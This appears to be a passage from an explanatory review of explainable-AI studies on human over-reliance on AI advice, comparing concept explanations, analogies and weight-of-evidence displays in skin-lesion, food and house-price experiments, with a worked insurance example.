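Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because nobody can predict an AI's answer without studying the explanation, whereas someone judging a plate of food can look at the food, glance at the recommendation and decide. Participants in the husky and wolf experiments also predicted a network's answers, so those results may not hold when people make the decisions themselves. Thinking aloud may also change how people use explanations. When 11 people talked through the real decisions, most preferred the similar plates, as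 did the people who had predicted the AI's answers. Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues also thought aloud, so they may have examined the explanations more closely than people normally would.

Explanations helped overall with the food decisions. People were right 74% of the time with explanations, 68% with the recommendation alone and 46% with no AI.

### When would concepts persuade in the same way?

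The ingredient list is the closest of these explanations to a list of concepts. Some of its errors were visible, such as apples and beets that the AI had mistaken for avocados and bacon. People still gave the wrong answer about half the time when the AI was wrong, so they may not check concepts even when anyone can recognise them.

The other findings apply to concepts only if reviewers can ignore concepts as easily as word scores or bar charts. They usually can, because they can make a decision without looking at the concepts. Even letting reviewers correct concepts doesn't force them to check, since many never use the option. Wrong concepts would also have to look plausible, as "insured driver liable" does above a sentence that resembles an admission, unlike "striped chest" beside a plain bird. Finally, reviewers can compare a concept with their intuition only if they know what it implies.

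He, Balayn and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, tested what happens when they don't. They asked 280 laypeople to judge whether 14 skin lesions were benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI that was right about ten of them. Each person was in one of five groups:

- **Label only:** the AI's prediction.
- **Concepts:** also a line such as "absence of Streaks - type 1: strong evidence".
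- **Concepts with their meaning:** a sentence stating that such streaks are a sign of malignancy, so their absence suggests a benign lesion.
- **Analogy:** the same sentence, plus a comparison with a beak as a definite sign of a bird.
- **Analogy on demand:** the comparison appeared only after a click.

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer when they had been wrong and it was right, and how often they kept their own answer when they had been right and it was wrong.

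| | Switched to a right prediction | Resisted a wrong prediction | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 53% | 32% | 63% |
| Concepts | 49% | 48% | 64% |
| Concepts with their meaning | 70% | 35% | 65% |
| Analogy | 54% | 39% | 62% |
| Analogy on demand | 58% | 43% | 63% |

People accepted correct advice significantly more often when they were told what the concepts meant than when they saw only the concepts' names. Showing the names alone did not help. He and colleagues take this as confirmation that lack of knowledge had kept people from using the concepts. But people who knew the meanings resisted wrong predictions less often than those who saw only the names, so the explanation may also have become more persuasive. The differences in resisting wrong predictions and in final accuracy were not statistically significant.

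The analogies seem to have undone the benefit. Readers can learn from the beak analogy how strong the evidence is supposed to be, but not how to recognise a streak or whether this lesion has one. Only 39% of those offered analogies found them helpful. Some comparisons may have been distracting or unconvincing, and He and colleagues suggest tailoring them to the reader's experience.

### Evidence without a recommendation

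A different approach is for the AI to recommend nothing. The reviewer picks a possible answer, called a hypothesis, and sees the evidence for and against it, then does the same for the alternatives. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h*:

weight of evidence = log[*P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*)]

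The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A positive result supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the evidence is irrelevant.

Suppose an insurer has counted how often three concepts appear in past accounts by drivers who were liable and drivers who weren't. With invented numbers and natural logarithms, the evidence for "insured driver liable" would be:

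| Concept | Liable drivers | Other drivers | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light | 30% | 5% | log 6 = +1.79 |
| Other driver speeding | 10% | 20% | log 0.5 = −0.69 |
| Wet road | 40% | 40% | log 1 = 0 |
| Total | | | log 3 = +1.10 |

The total means the evidence triples the odds of liability. If half of all insured drivers are liable, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or a probability of 75%. If only a quarter are, the same evidence brings the probability to 50%. Adding the weights assumes that the concepts occur independently within each group of drivers. Including both "skidded" and "wet road" could count the same rain twice.

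Le and colleagues tested the approach with 302 laypeople, who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw the AI's recommendation with the evidence for that price. Another saw the same evidence without the recommendation. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels, also without a recommendation.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on every price |
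|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

When people saw evidence on every price, they agreed with wrong predictions much less often and took no longer. Their confidence also better matched whether they were right. They disagreed with correct predictions more often too, but this increase was smaller than the drop in agreement with wrong ones.

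Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If these rates stayed the same with a more accurate AI, and everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction chose the right price, the recommendation would lead to more correct answers once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. People might well behave differently with a better AI, but a test in which half the predictions are wrong favours any design that makes people agree less.

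Evidence can mislead reviewers, just as a recommendation can. For one house, all the evidence on a "medium" price was positive, and there was strong evidence against "high", the correct answer. Everyone who saw the evidence on every price chose "medium". In a separate study of 95 people who explained their choices, some noticed when two prices had similar support, which a single recommendation would have hidden.

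The same approach is technically feasible with concepts. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that calculates the weight of evidence that named features, such as irregular streaks, provide for each of seven skin diagnoses. The tool's models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, but the paper reports no test with doctors or other users.

### Which designs have evidence behind them?

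*Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that most remedies for over-reliance either get people to consider the evidence for themselves or help them understand how reliable the AI is. Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's prediction is a remedy of the first kind, and it has the most support. Spillner and colleagues cite a large study by Green and Chen in which it improved the joint performance of people and AI. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this and two similar designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people liked them less.

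Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice are more likely to under-rely on it. Le and colleagues describe studies in which radiologists who judged first used AI advice less, even though the AI was more accurate. People who overestimate their own ability may be especially hard to persuade. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found in a study of 249 people, which *Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarises, that such people tended to reject advice they should have accepted. Judging first also does little to catch errors that the reviewer and the AI share, because people hardly read an explanation when the AI agrees with them.

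Showing reviewers opposing evidence has moderate support. The house-price experiment was large and randomised, and it found a substantial reduction in over-reliance, but it involved laypeople, an unusually inaccurate AI and features instead of concepts. It also removed the recommendation, so it doesn't show what would happen if an insurer kept the prediction and added the strongest sentence against it. That version would be easy to add to an existing display and should be tested separately.

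Training reviewers on cases the AI gets wrong is the least tested of these ideas. In the closest evidence, examples that revealed the AI's past mistakes helped, but participants saw them while deciding, not beforehand. General warnings have had mixed results. One made some people more critical in the dog-breed experiment, but another had little effect in the second railway experiment.

An insurer could test such training by having some adjusters practise on claims where a wrong prediction came with a convincing highlight, and others on randomly chosen claims. Both groups would then review new claims with a mix of correct and wrong predictions. The new claims need to include correct predictions because training on errors could just teach adjusters to reject the AI more often.
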